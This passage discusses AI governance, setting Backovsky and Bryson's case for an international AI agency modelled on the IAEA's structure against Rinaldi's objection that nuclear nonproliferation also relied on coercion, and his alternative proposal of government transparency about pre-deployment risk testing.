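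Backovsky and Bryson, in *Going Nuclear?* (2023), give the best argument for copying the IAEA. They value its structure more than its inspection methods, because its central staff has technical skill and enough independence to contradict a powerful member, as the agency did over Iraq in 2003. They also note that the agency had thirteen years to gain experience before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it a much larger job in 1970. On this view, governments should found an AI agency before they agree on what it will enforce.

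Rinaldi objects that institutions alone did not limit the spread of nuclear weapons. He quotes the nuclear experts Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda, who attribute several of the main successes to coercion, such as American threats to South Korea and Taiwan and Israeli air raids on Iraq and Syria. An AI agency could copy the IAEA's staff and procedures without having such coercion behind it. Rinaldi would start with openness instead, for example by having the US government publish which risks it had tested for before using a powerful AI system, and which findings would stop it from using one.
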